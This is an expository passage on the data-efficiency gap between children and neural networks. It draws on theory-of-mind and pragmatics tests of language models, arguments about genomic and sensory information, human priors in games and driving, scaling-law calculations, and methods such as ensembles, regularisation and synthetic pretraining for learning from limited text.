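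| 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

When the sentence uses "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model nearly always picks the fridge, much as a three-year-old would. When it uses "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model nearly always picks the garage, even if David watched Marta move the wine there. That model would have scored 94 percent on a test that used only false-belief stories with "thinks".

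A reasonable explanation for this bias is that English speakers tend to say someone "thinks" something when they doubt it, and "knows" when they don't. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, and its size was in the middle of the range for models. To check that the word caused the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues took the difference between a model's internal activity on the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions, then added it to the model's internal activity on new "goes to get" stories. This made the model better at false-belief stories and worse at stories in which the character had watched the move.

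Kouwenhoven and colleagues also confirmed that none of the 192 stories was in OLMo 2's training data. The plot is still familiar, however, and they suggest that settling the matter would require training a model on text with such stories removed.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for the components of Qwen2.5-14B that produce its answer to the task. One group of components tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another retrieves the answer. The first group isn't specific to minds, since it also helps with false photographs, which show where something was before it moved. This suggests that the model does more than repeat memorised stories, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has components specific to beliefs.

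### How performance grows with text

Learning to reason about false beliefs takes far more text than learning grammar. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that OLMo 2 reached 80 percent on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, after 0.05 percent of its training tokens, but beat chance on false-belief tests only after 12.5 percent. That is 250 times as much text (they write 25 times, which doesn't match their percentages). For the 13-billion-parameter version, which trained on about 5 trillion tokens, those percentages correspond to about 2.5 billion and 625 billion tokens. At one token per word, 625 billion tokens is about 12,500 times the number of words a five-year-old has heard. At two tokens per word, it is about 6,250 times.

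In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested OLMo 2 and an older model family, Pythia, on the same stories throughout training. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, after up to 299 billion tokens. The smallest OLMo 2 model did no better after 4 trillion. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in training.

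Trott and colleagues compared finished models and found a different result. Models with ten times as many parameters had about 8 points higher accuracy, while the number of training tokens made no significant difference. Both findings can be true if a model needs enough parameters as well as enough text, so that more text helps little when the model is too small. Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in ways other than the amount of training text, so we can't attribute the whole difference in their results to tokens.

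The ability was also fragile once it appeared. As we would expect, OLMo 2 learned to report where an object was before it learned to report where a character believed it was. But when asked where Marta "thinks" the wine is, the 13-billion-parameter model favoured the garage, even though Marta had moved the wine to the fridge herself.

Pythia's corpus was well over a thousand times the size of the 100 million words that BabyLM allows. A model trained on only 100 million words of ordinary text is therefore unlikely to do better than chance on these stories.

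### What small models learn about conversation

Models trained on 100 million words can learn some of the norms of conversation. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) tested them on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules, such as being truthful and relevant. The test expanded 25 short exchanges from a 1996 study of children to 2,250, with help from GPT-4. Each exchange has a question with a suitable reply and an unsuitable one, and a model chooses correctly if it gives the suitable reply a higher probability. In the 1996 study, eight children with an average age of six to seven heard puppets give the two replies and had to pick the silly one. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

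| Rule | GPT-2, 10 million words | GPT-2, 100 million words | OLMo-1B, 3 trillion tokens | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say enough | 59 | 60 | 76 | 58 |
| Don't say too much | 59 | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| Be truthful | 61 | 76 | 83 | 100 |
| Be relevant | 66 | 72 | 84 | 100 |
| Be polite | 80 | 76 | 67 | 93 |
| Overall | 65 | 70 | 79 | 86 |

Training GPT-2 on ten times as much text raised its overall score by 5 points. OLMo-1B had more parameters and was trained on roughly 30,000 times as much text as that second GPT-2 model, but scored only 9 points higher. Six-year-olds scored highest despite having heard well under 100 million words, so they appear to have learned these norms from far less language than OLMo-1B did.

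Eight children are a very small sample, though, and the gap varies with the rule. The children did little better than chance at judging whether a reply gave enough information, and OLMo-1B beat them there. The politeness scores may reflect the method more than the models' social knowledge. If someone asks whether you like their dress, "I hate it" is rude, but it could be a common phrase in web text, so a model that gives it a high probability may be right about how people write.

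BabyLM's own tests add little evidence. EWoK includes items about social situations, but Charpentier and colleagues report only an overall score, which stays close to chance.

### Why conversation matters for children

For children, the kind of experience matters as well as the amount. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite research linking success on false-belief tests to mastering particular language, including verbs such as "think" and sentences that contain another sentence ("Anna thinks that the shop is open"). Trott and colleagues note that some of the research is only correlational.

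Many deaf children of hearing parents first encounter a sign language when they start school, and these children tend to pass false-belief tests years later than hearing children or deaf children who have signed from birth. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, cite a study of people learning a new sign language, which concluded that language promotes the understanding of false beliefs.

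Late signers have watched people act on their beliefs all their lives, so a lack of chances to observe others can't explain the delay. They have missed conversation, including talk about what other people want and think. Learning a first language late may also slow other abilities that the tests require, so it is hard to say how much of the delay comes from missing such talk. But an hour of watching people clearly can't replace an hour of talking with them, and a single total for social data would treat the two as equal.

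## Does the difference lie in what children start with and what they experience?

Children have other advantages over most networks besides conversation. Frank also listed their evolutionary history and their senses, and older learners benefit from what they learned before researchers began counting their data. If these advantages explained the whole gap, a network with the same starting point and the same experience would learn as quickly as a child.

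### Could evolution have done the pretraining?

Some people compare evolution to pretraining and childhood to fine-tuning. If they are right, young animals should be able to do a lot with little experience, and many can. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, points out that a colt can walk within hours and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and mice raised by the other species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. Evolution also had plenty of data, from the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

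But whatever evolution learned has to pass through the genome, which is small. Each of its 3 billion base pairs can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits of information, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador assumes a brain of 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand connections each. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would need:

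$$10^{14} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* assumes only one bit per connection and still arrives at 10¹⁴ bits, about 17,000 times too many. Both calculations understate the gap, because the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel concludes that evolution can't have stored anything like the weights of a frontier model in the genome, since those weights take up terabytes. This argument is weaker for small models, because at two bytes per weight, the genome's 750 megabytes could hold 375 million weights, three times as many as Frank's GPT-2 had. Still, the genome can't contain English or Japanese, since any baby can learn either.

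We can also treat the genome as a store of data. At roughly 4 bits per token, its capacity of 6 billion bits is equivalent to 1.5 billion tokens of text. That is about 40 times the most that a three-year-old is likely to have heard, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 800,000 times as much as the child heard. The genome would be too small to explain this gap if every bit were equally useful, but a few bits that specify the right rule could save a learner an enormous amount of data.

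### What a small code can do

The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Zador argues that genomes contain rules like this. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such rules could also encode useful skills.

The researchers gave each neuron in a network a short binary label. A much smaller network, which stood in for the genome, took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and restarted the large network from the small one's approximation of those weights. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times.

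The large network for reading handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters and scored about 98 percent after ordinary training. A small network with 322 times fewer parameters could generate a version of it that scored 94 percent without further training. With 1,038 times fewer parameters, the generated version scored 79 percent. On a simple video game, the method worked almost perfectly up to a compression of about 3,500 times. The brain would need far more compression, but Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the minimum size of the code grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks should allow more compression.

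A network can start well without learning faster, though. On a set of colour photographs, a network generated from a compressed code began at 76 percent accuracy, while a random one began at 10 percent. It then improved no faster than a random network that had been trained to the same score. An inheritance of this kind would start a child further along the same learning curve. Suppose a child reaches some level of language after 40 million words and a model reaches it after a trillion. If both are on the same curve, the child must have started with the equivalent of nearly a trillion words of training.

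Compression sped up learning in some cases. A simulated cheetah adapted to stronger gravity faster when it started from a compressed code. The uncompressed version first had to unlearn tricks such as sliding on its back. But a network with an inherited ability to read digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than an untrained one. A compact prior therefore seems to help most when new tasks are similar to old ones, and evolution had little time to adapt humans to language. In an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas suggests that infants inherit a readiness for general kinds of reasoning and learning that have very little to do with language.

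### Inherited rewards

Adam Marblestone, who used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, suspects that evolution mainly supplied goals for learning. In his interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he says that language models learn from one simple loss function, while the brain may have many loss and reward functions, each for a different area and stage of development, which together create a curriculum.

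Marblestone draws on a theory by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. In this theory, the cortex and some other areas learn almost everything from experience, while older areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate responses. For example, the older areas might make a child flinch at anything small and dark that skitters towards them. Part of the amygdala then learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex has learned to recognise. Eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to trigger the flinch, although evolution supplied no information about words.

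Rules like this would take up very little of the genome. Patel compares them to a thousand lines of computer code, which at 80 characters a line is 80 kilobytes, or about one ten-thousandth of the genome. Marblestone also points to surveys of the mouse brain that found a much greater variety of cells in the areas with innate responses than in the cortex. We would expect this if evolution had to wire many special-purpose circuits there, but it doesn't show whether those circuits make learning faster.

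Some evidence from AI suggests that rewards matter. A post on the forum LessWrong cites Agent57, a game-playing system with a built-in reward for novelty. It beat the standard human score on every game in a collection of 57 Atari games, including some in which earlier systems almost never found a reward. Agent57 explored better than those systems, but this doesn't show that it needed as little practice as a person. Nobody appears to have trained a network with a child's rewards on a child's amount of language, so we can't say how much of the language gap those rewards would close. According to the same post, Byrnes, who joined the discussion, thinks most of the gap comes from how the brain learns and plans rather than from its rewards.

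Patel raises another problem for any explanation based on evolution. Even if trillions of tokens of pretraining only bring a network up to the level of a newborn, a pretrained network should then learn new skills as easily as people do. But AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

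### Learning a game without familiar cues

An adult who learns a new video game in two minutes has had decades of practice with objects, gravity and keys. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this experience helps. They built a simple platform game and had 40 people play it without instructions. The players finished in about a minute, using 3,000 key presses. Another 40 people needed 6,500 key presses to finish the same game with unfamiliar textures, where nothing looked like a ladder or a monster. A learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million actions for each version. People therefore needed about 1,300 times fewer actions than the program in the original game, but only about 600 times fewer with the unfamiliar textures.

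The researchers then built a larger game and changed one kind of cue at a time, with 120 new players for each version.

| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous objects look attractive, and useful ones look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
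| As with empty space above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Because so many players gave up, the researchers more than doubled the pay.

The learning program couldn't solve the larger game, but Dubey and colleagues tested it on altered versions of the small one. The program did about equally well when they hid what objects were, where they were, or which surfaces would support the player. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its image network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patterns the same way.

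If removing all the cues slowed people down as much in the small game as in the large one, the human advantage would fall from about 1,300 times to 120. This estimate is rough because the games differ and one measure is time while the other is actions. Even without the cues, people still had much of what they had learned from earlier experience, including that things fall, that the arrow keys move a character, and that games have goals. The researchers made an even harder version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and had great trouble finishing it themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

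Experience can also make people do worse. In another game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and collected almost four times as much reward as the players. Experience may hinder children less than adults. Dubey and colleagues cite work by Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues (2014) on causal relationships that children learn better than adults do.

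### Learning to drive

The teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already been awake for about 93,000 hours. According to the LessWrong post, Waymo's cars have driven roughly 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 333 million for Tesla. Waymo's total is about 330,000 times the teenager's driving practice, but only about 70 times the teenager's waking hours. For Tesla, the ratios are about 17 million and 3,600.

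Neither total is a precise measure of training data. Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles, and Tesla may not have trained on everything its customers drove. The companies also want their systems to drive much more safely than a teenager who has just passed the test, and the last improvements in reliability will probably take the most data.

Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data is unfair, but argues that counting the teenager's earlier experience doesn't remove the difference. Suppose a learning algorithm spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then got 30 hours in a car. Byrnes says no existing algorithm could then drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it already, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla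 have done.

The post's author replied that there was a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. That system would need over a thousand times more memory than Tesla's current cars have. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, which is less time than a teenager has spent awake but nearly 900 times as long as the teenager practices driving, so even this optimistic guess wouldn't match what Byrnes describes.

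Language models show that earlier training can make a network learn quickly. According to the post, a frontier model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the manual once. Patel's complaint about the hundreds of experts concerns skills that developers train into the weights. The model's weights don't change when it reads a manual, whereas a person who reads one can improve with practice over the following months.

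### How much a child sees

Earlier experience can't explain the gap in language itself, because we count a child's words from birth. But we don't usually count what the child sees. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. The child has therefore taken in:

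$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, has received 2 × 10¹³ bytes. On these figures, the child has received nearly 60 times as much data as the model, and by age 12 would have received about 170 times as much.

Measurements from the retina suggest a much lower rate than LeCun's 160 million bits a second. Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated, in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), that the million or so output cells of a human retina send about 10 million bits a second. The LessWrong post adds a fifth for the second eye, since both eyes see much the same scene, and compares the total at age 12 with 40 trillion tokens of text. The child's total is about four times the model's if each token takes up two bytes, and about 15 times if each token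 carries 4 bits of information.

LeCun has since also used a lower figure. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through vision, roughly as much as all the text on the internet.

Even the corrected figure depends on where along the visual system we measure. Discover's *The Information Entering Our Brains Dwarfs the Amount Coming Out* puts the flow from eye to brain at about 100 million bits a second. *The restless brain* puts it at one million bits a second, of which 10,000 reach the main input layer of the visual cortex. In the table, we multiply each rate by the 200 million seconds that the post assumes a child has been awake by age 12, then divide the result by 160 trillion bits (40 trillion tokens at 4 bits each).

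| Source of the rate | Bits per second | Child's visual data divided by the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's estimate for the optic nerves | 160 million | 200 |
| Discover, eye to brain | 100 million | 125 |
| Koch and colleagues, adjusted for two eyes | 12 million | 15 |
| *The restless brain*, leaving the retina | 1 million | 1.25 |
| *The restless brain*, reaching the visual cortex | 10,000 | 0.0125 |

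A bit of vision is almost certainly less useful than a bit of text, at least for learning language. A child looking at a wall for a minute receives hundreds of millions of bits and learns very little from most of them. If the two kinds of bits were equally useful, most of the rates above would eliminate the gap. Patel converts a person's sensory experience up to adulthood into tokens and gets tens to hundreds of billions. If the figure is 100 billion, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still received 330 times as much.

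Vision could help in a way these totals don't capture. A toddler who hears "zebra" at the zoo already knows what animals are and only has to learn the name for this one, while a network trained on text has to work out what a zebra is from the words around its name. The network trained on Sam's headcam video learned a few dozen nouns in much the same way as a toddler. But adding images to BabyLM models has not improved their language, so we have no direct evidence yet that vision lets a network learn grammar from fewer words.

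### People who are born blind or deafblind

If the quantity of sensory data made people intelligent, people who receive much less of it should learn less. Byrnes argues that people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as everyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Neither cites a study, and deafblind people vary widely in when they lost each sense and how soon they had access to language. Even so, many blind people have no trouble with language or reasoning, so vision isn't essential to either.

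The argument also rules out sensory data in general only if little of that data comes through the other senses. Byrnes thinks, from memory, that vision supplies over 99 percent of the total, and vision and hearing together over 99.5 percent. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites older estimates of 10 million bits a second for vision, one million for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, and 1,000 for taste. By those estimates, a person who can neither see nor hear still receives about a tenth of the usual total. Over 12 years that comes to 2.2 × 10¹⁴ bits, slightly more than the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. By Byrnes's percentages, the same person would receive less than a tenth of the information in that text.

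In either case, losing at least nine-tenths of the data seems to have little effect on general intelligence, so the total number of bits seems unlikely to explain why children learn efficiently. Touch and movement could still be enough to give words their meaning, because a child can learn what a cup is by holding one. Frontier models also train on many images, which these comparisons leave out, but they still learn less efficiently than people.

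### Choosing what to learn

Children also influence what they experience. *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025) describes Caroline Rowland and colleagues' theory that children learn language faster than AI because of how they learn, regardless of how much they hear. Children crawl towards toys, put things in their mouths and point at what interests them, and adults respond. As their bodies and social skills develop, they create new opportunities to learn. The theory brings together evidence from several fields, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many fewer words children need to hear because they learn actively.

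In principle, learners who choose their own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a child wants to know how far a toy can hang over the edge of a table before it falls, and there are a thousand possible positions. If the child only sees toys in random positions, finding the exact point will take about a thousand examples. If the child instead tries the middle position, and then keeps trying the middle of the range that could still contain the point, it will take only ten.

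Babies seem to choose sensibly what to look at from early on. The psychologist Rebecca Saxe told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences about a study in which 144 babies repeatedly watched the same animated animals and occasionally saw a new one. They looked longer at new animals than at familiar ones, as a mathematical model of efficient exploration predicted. Older children set themselves odder problems. Laura Schulz, another psychologist there, gives the example of toddlers putting clothespins on a cat, which nobody has told them to do.

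Choosing what to experience helps less with learning language, because children can't decide which sentences adults will say. They can point at a dog and hear "dog", but they can't easily arrange to hear the rare sentences that would show which rule for forming questions is correct. Children in some communities hear little speech meant for them and still learn to talk, so basic language can't require much responsive conversation. Such conversation may matter more for learning about minds, which late signers find very difficult.

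Experiments have so far found little benefit to networks from interaction or from seeing what a child chose to look at. BabyLM models that learned by interacting with a teacher model did no better than models that only read text. Training on headcam video from adults gave about the same results on ImageNet as training on headcam video from children. But a child's choices presumably suit the child better than they suit a network that watches the recording later, so a fair test would let the network choose what it sees.

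Frank notes that products such as ChatGPT probably succeed in conversation because they were trained on people's feedback, a limited kind of interaction. That training comes after the model has read hundreds of billions of words or more, so it can't explain how children learn from so few.

### Matching the starting points

The gap between how quickly a person and a network learn a new task shrinks the most when we count earlier experience. Counting a teenager's whole life cuts the ratio for Waymo's driving from 330,000 to about 70. When a simple game lacks familiar cues, people play it much more like an untrained program, and a pretrained language model can learn a new notation about as readily as a person. In these cases, much of the apparent gap comes from comparing an experienced learner with a beginner.

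The gap in first-language learning hardly changes, because the count already starts at birth. It would close only if inherited rules or sensory experience could substitute for hundreds of billions of words or more, and no evidence from networks suggests that either comes close. The gap in intuitive physics also persists. V-JEPA 2 trained on over 16 times as many hours of video as an 18-year-old has spent awake, and still scored near chance on a test that people found easy. Experience can't be the whole explanation for this gap, because Aw and colleagues trained two networks on the same children's videos and only one did well on their physics test.

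## Does the difference lie in size or in the way of learning?

By the usual estimates, the human brain is larger than any current frontier model. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 20 times as large. Larger models usually need less data to reach a given loss, so size could be part of the reason children learn from so little data.

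The brain may also learn in a different way. Researchers can't change how a child learns, but they can change how a network learns and measure how much data the change saves.

### How much data size can save

The Chinchilla scaling law adds the loss from a model's limited size, A/N^α, to the loss from its limited data, B/D^β. Training takes computation roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. The loss is lowest when a one percent increase in either would remove the same amount of it:

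$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

A model that meets this condition is compute-optimal. Its size term is β/α times its data term, so the two terms add up to (1 + β/α) times the data term.

If the model became infinitely large, the size term would vanish. The data term could then grow to equal the old total without making the loss any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that would now be enough, the saving is:

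$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which gives a saving of about 8.5-fold. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law in 2024 and got about 0.35 and 0.37, which gives a saving of about 7-fold. Patel rounds the answer to 10. The same calculation gives the saving for smaller increases in size.

| Increase in size | Data saved, original constants | Data saved, refitted constants |
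|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 20 times (Patel's figures for the brain) | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| Infinite | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

A network the size of a brain would therefore still need almost a quarter of the data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 165,000 times as much text as an 18-year-old has taken in, and dividing that by 8.5 leaves a ratio of about 19,000. Even Frank's lowest ratio, 1,250, would still be about 150 after the same division. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

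The saving is larger for a model that is small relative to its training data. Companies often build such models because they are cheaper to run. If such a model's size term were twice its data term, an infinitely large model could match it with about 1/50 of the data under the original constants, or 1/20 under the refitted ones.

This may matter most for driving, because the network has to fit on the car's computer. According to the LessWrong post, Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters of 4 bits each. The brain has about three thousand times as many synapses. The post's author suspects that this difference largely explains why self-driving systems need so much data, though the constants above come from text and may not apply to driving.

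### Why the formula may mislead

The calculation estimates how much data a larger model would need to match a smaller model's loss. A child never reaches that loss, since even the language models of 2022 predicted the next token better than people do. The result is therefore not an estimate of how much text a brain-sized network would need to talk like a five-year-old.

It also extends the law far beyond the experiments that support it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on plentiful text in a single pass. When text is scarce, a model with too many parameters may overfit, meaning that it memorises incidental details of its training text and predicts new text less well. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with the usual settings, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

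The best size also depends on the test. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* compared models of 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters trained on 10 to 100 million words. Grammar scores soon levelled off as the models grew, but scores on a test of what things are like and what they can do kept rising when the models were trained on at least 50 million words.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size and data terms simply add in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens, and tuned the training separately for each combination. Cutting the text from 400 to 100 million tokens raised the loss of larger models more, whereas it would have raised every model's loss by the same amount if the terms simply added. A formula in which size and data interact predicted the 400-million-token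 results from the results on less text with about a fifth of the additive formula's error.

If a shortage of text also harms larger models more than smaller ones at frontier scale, the Chinchilla law overstates how much data a larger model can save. The experiments used models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, so applying their results to frontier models is another long extrapolation.

Byrnes accepts that the brain could in principle be an enormous language model that learns efficiently because of its size. He rejects the idea partly because people keep learning throughout life, because they plan using a model of the world, and because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

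### Repetition, regularisation and ensembles

Companies have had little reason to train on less text, because new text was usually cheaper than the extra computation needed to make up for it. That may change. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the amount of text on the web grows by 3 percent, while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples.

The simplest way to train a model with less text is to repeat the text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes through a corpus work almost as well as training on the same total amount of new text. After that, the benefit fades quickly. A developer can therefore manage with about a quarter of the text, but a repeated pass takes as much computation as a pass through new text.

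Regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising, makes more passes over the same text useful. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. Their larger models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. With that setting, their largest model did as well on 200 million tokens as the standard recipe would have done on 2.09 times as much text.

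Larger models now always did better, and a fitted curve implied that an infinitely large model would need 2.29 times less data. A model with 1.4 billion parameters therefore already had most of the benefit of size. The exponent for size was 1.02 on this curve, compared with 0.34 in the Chinchilla law, so the loss approached its limit much faster as models grew.

Kim and colleagues then trained an ensemble, which is several networks whose predictions are averaged. The networks learned from the same text, but each had different starting weights and saw the examples in a different order. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single network of any size. One theory is that several features of a text may each be enough to predict a word, and that a single network tends to learn only one of them, with different networks learning different ones.

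The best ensemble trained had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each and was as good as having 3.75 times as much data. For infinitely many networks of infinite size, the estimate rises to 5.17 times. The 5.17 already includes the benefit of size, so we can't multiply it by the factor of 8.5 from the Chinchilla law.

A compute-optimal model for 200 million tokens has about 10 million parameters, and each of the ensemble's five members was 140 times that size. If each member made 16 passes over the data, as Kim and colleagues' rule for ensembles implies, the ensemble used about 11,000 times as much computation as the small model would need for a single pass.

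Much of this extra computation can be limited to training. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks to generate new text, then trained one network of the same size on that text and the original corpus. The new network kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage over a single network and took an eighth as much computation to run.

### The Slowrun results

The largest measured saving in data comes from Slowrun, a 2026 benchmark that gives everyone the same 100 million tokens of web text and sets no limit on computation. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) started from an ensemble of eight networks with 1.8 billion parameters each. That ensemble needed about a tenth of the data that the benchmark's reference model would need to reach the same loss.

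Training every member of the ensemble from scratch is wasteful, so the researchers took many members from each training run. Every two passes through the data, they raised the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, to push the network towards a different solution. They then lowered it so that the network could settle, and saved a copy. After a warm-up, each new copy also learned from the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next token. These probabilities show which wrong answers are nearly right, which the text alone doesn't. Finally, they used text kept out of training to decide how much each copy should count in the ensemble.

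With the same total of 256 passes, this raised the saving from about 10 times to about 12. Increasing the total to 960 passes raised it only to 12.9. The 256-pass version worked best when all 128 copies ran for every prediction, though 16 copies did nearly as well.

The corpus is about the size of a child's, but the model sees 96 billion tokens in training, counting repeats. That is about 480 times Patel's estimate of the words a person takes in by age 18. If a frontier developer could reduce the data it needs by a factor of 12.9, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would fall to about 2.6 trillion, still nearly 13,000 times Patel's estimate.

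### Synthetic text and artificial patterns

Another approach creates more training material from the same corpus. The LessWrong post describes synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025. They find pairs of documents on similar subjects, then train a model to write one document in each pair when given the other. That model writes new documents based on those in the corpus, and a second model trains on the original and new documents together.

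In training runs of up to a trillion tokens, the method produced up to about 60 percent of the improvement on question answering that came from 20 times as much distinct text. It requires extra computation for the search for similar documents, the writing model and the new documents. The search also relied on an existing model, and the comparison doesn't count that model's training data.

Before ordinary language training, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on patterns that contain no language. They filled a grid with random symbols and applied a rule repeatedly to produce a series of grids. The rule was a small random network that changed each cell according to its neighbours. They discarded the simplest patterns, turned the rest into sequences of tokens, and trained the transformer to predict the next token. To predict well, it had to work out the hidden rule for each sequence.

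Training first on about 160 million tokens of these patterns lowered perplexity by up to 6 percent. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) The patterns worked better as a first stage of training than ten times as many tokens of web text.

But the result depends heavily on the comparison. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) first reproduced an improvement of 5.4 percent. They then gave the networks' token representations smaller random starting values. Both versions improved, but the one without the patterns improved more, and the difference disappeared. They also found that restarting the training settings between two stages of web text made the result worse. Earlier comparisons had done this, which may be partly why web text seemed the poorer first stage.

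With total computation fixed, training on artificial patterns never lowered the loss more than spending the same time on language. Repeating a 100-million-token corpus worked better than every artificial alternative. When the patterns were added to the usual language training, they helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not with a billion. The patterns therefore help at about the amount of text a child receives, which is modest evidence that a network can acquire a useful prior for language without any language.

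### Changing the task or the network

Most of the reported advantage of diffusion language models over ordinary ones on scarce text came from training the ordinary models with too little weight decay. Diffusion models learn by filling gaps in text where a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all, is hidden. Like BabyLM's masked models, they therefore get something new from each pass through the same text. With the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues also found that a diffusion model had a lower loss than an ordinary one, 3.60 compared with 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion model's figure is an upper bound, so its true loss may be lower, and the two models are about equal.

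Hiding tokens still helps a little. When Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary model to predict the next token in partly hidden text as well as in complete text, it improved about as much as it would have with 1.3 times as much data. This method requires the model to process every batch of text twice.

Recursive transformers pass each token through the same block of weights several times. This adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text. Trained on about 10 million words, the recursive model in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* averaged 46.2 on three tests, compared with 45.1 for the best standard model. It did best with 16 repetitions and slightly worse with more. Trained on 100 million words, a recursive model with 404 million parameters averaged higher than a standard one three times its size.

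Other changes affect what the network learns from each sentence. A standard transformer represents each word using information about the features of earlier words. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* adds components that also use information about how two words are related. Models with these components scored higher on grammar, especially on subject-verb agreement. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* lets a model learn how to divide words into tokens while it trains. With 100 million words of training data, its best model averaged 3.2 points more than GPT-2 on tests that need no further training, but with 10 million words the same design brought no improvement.

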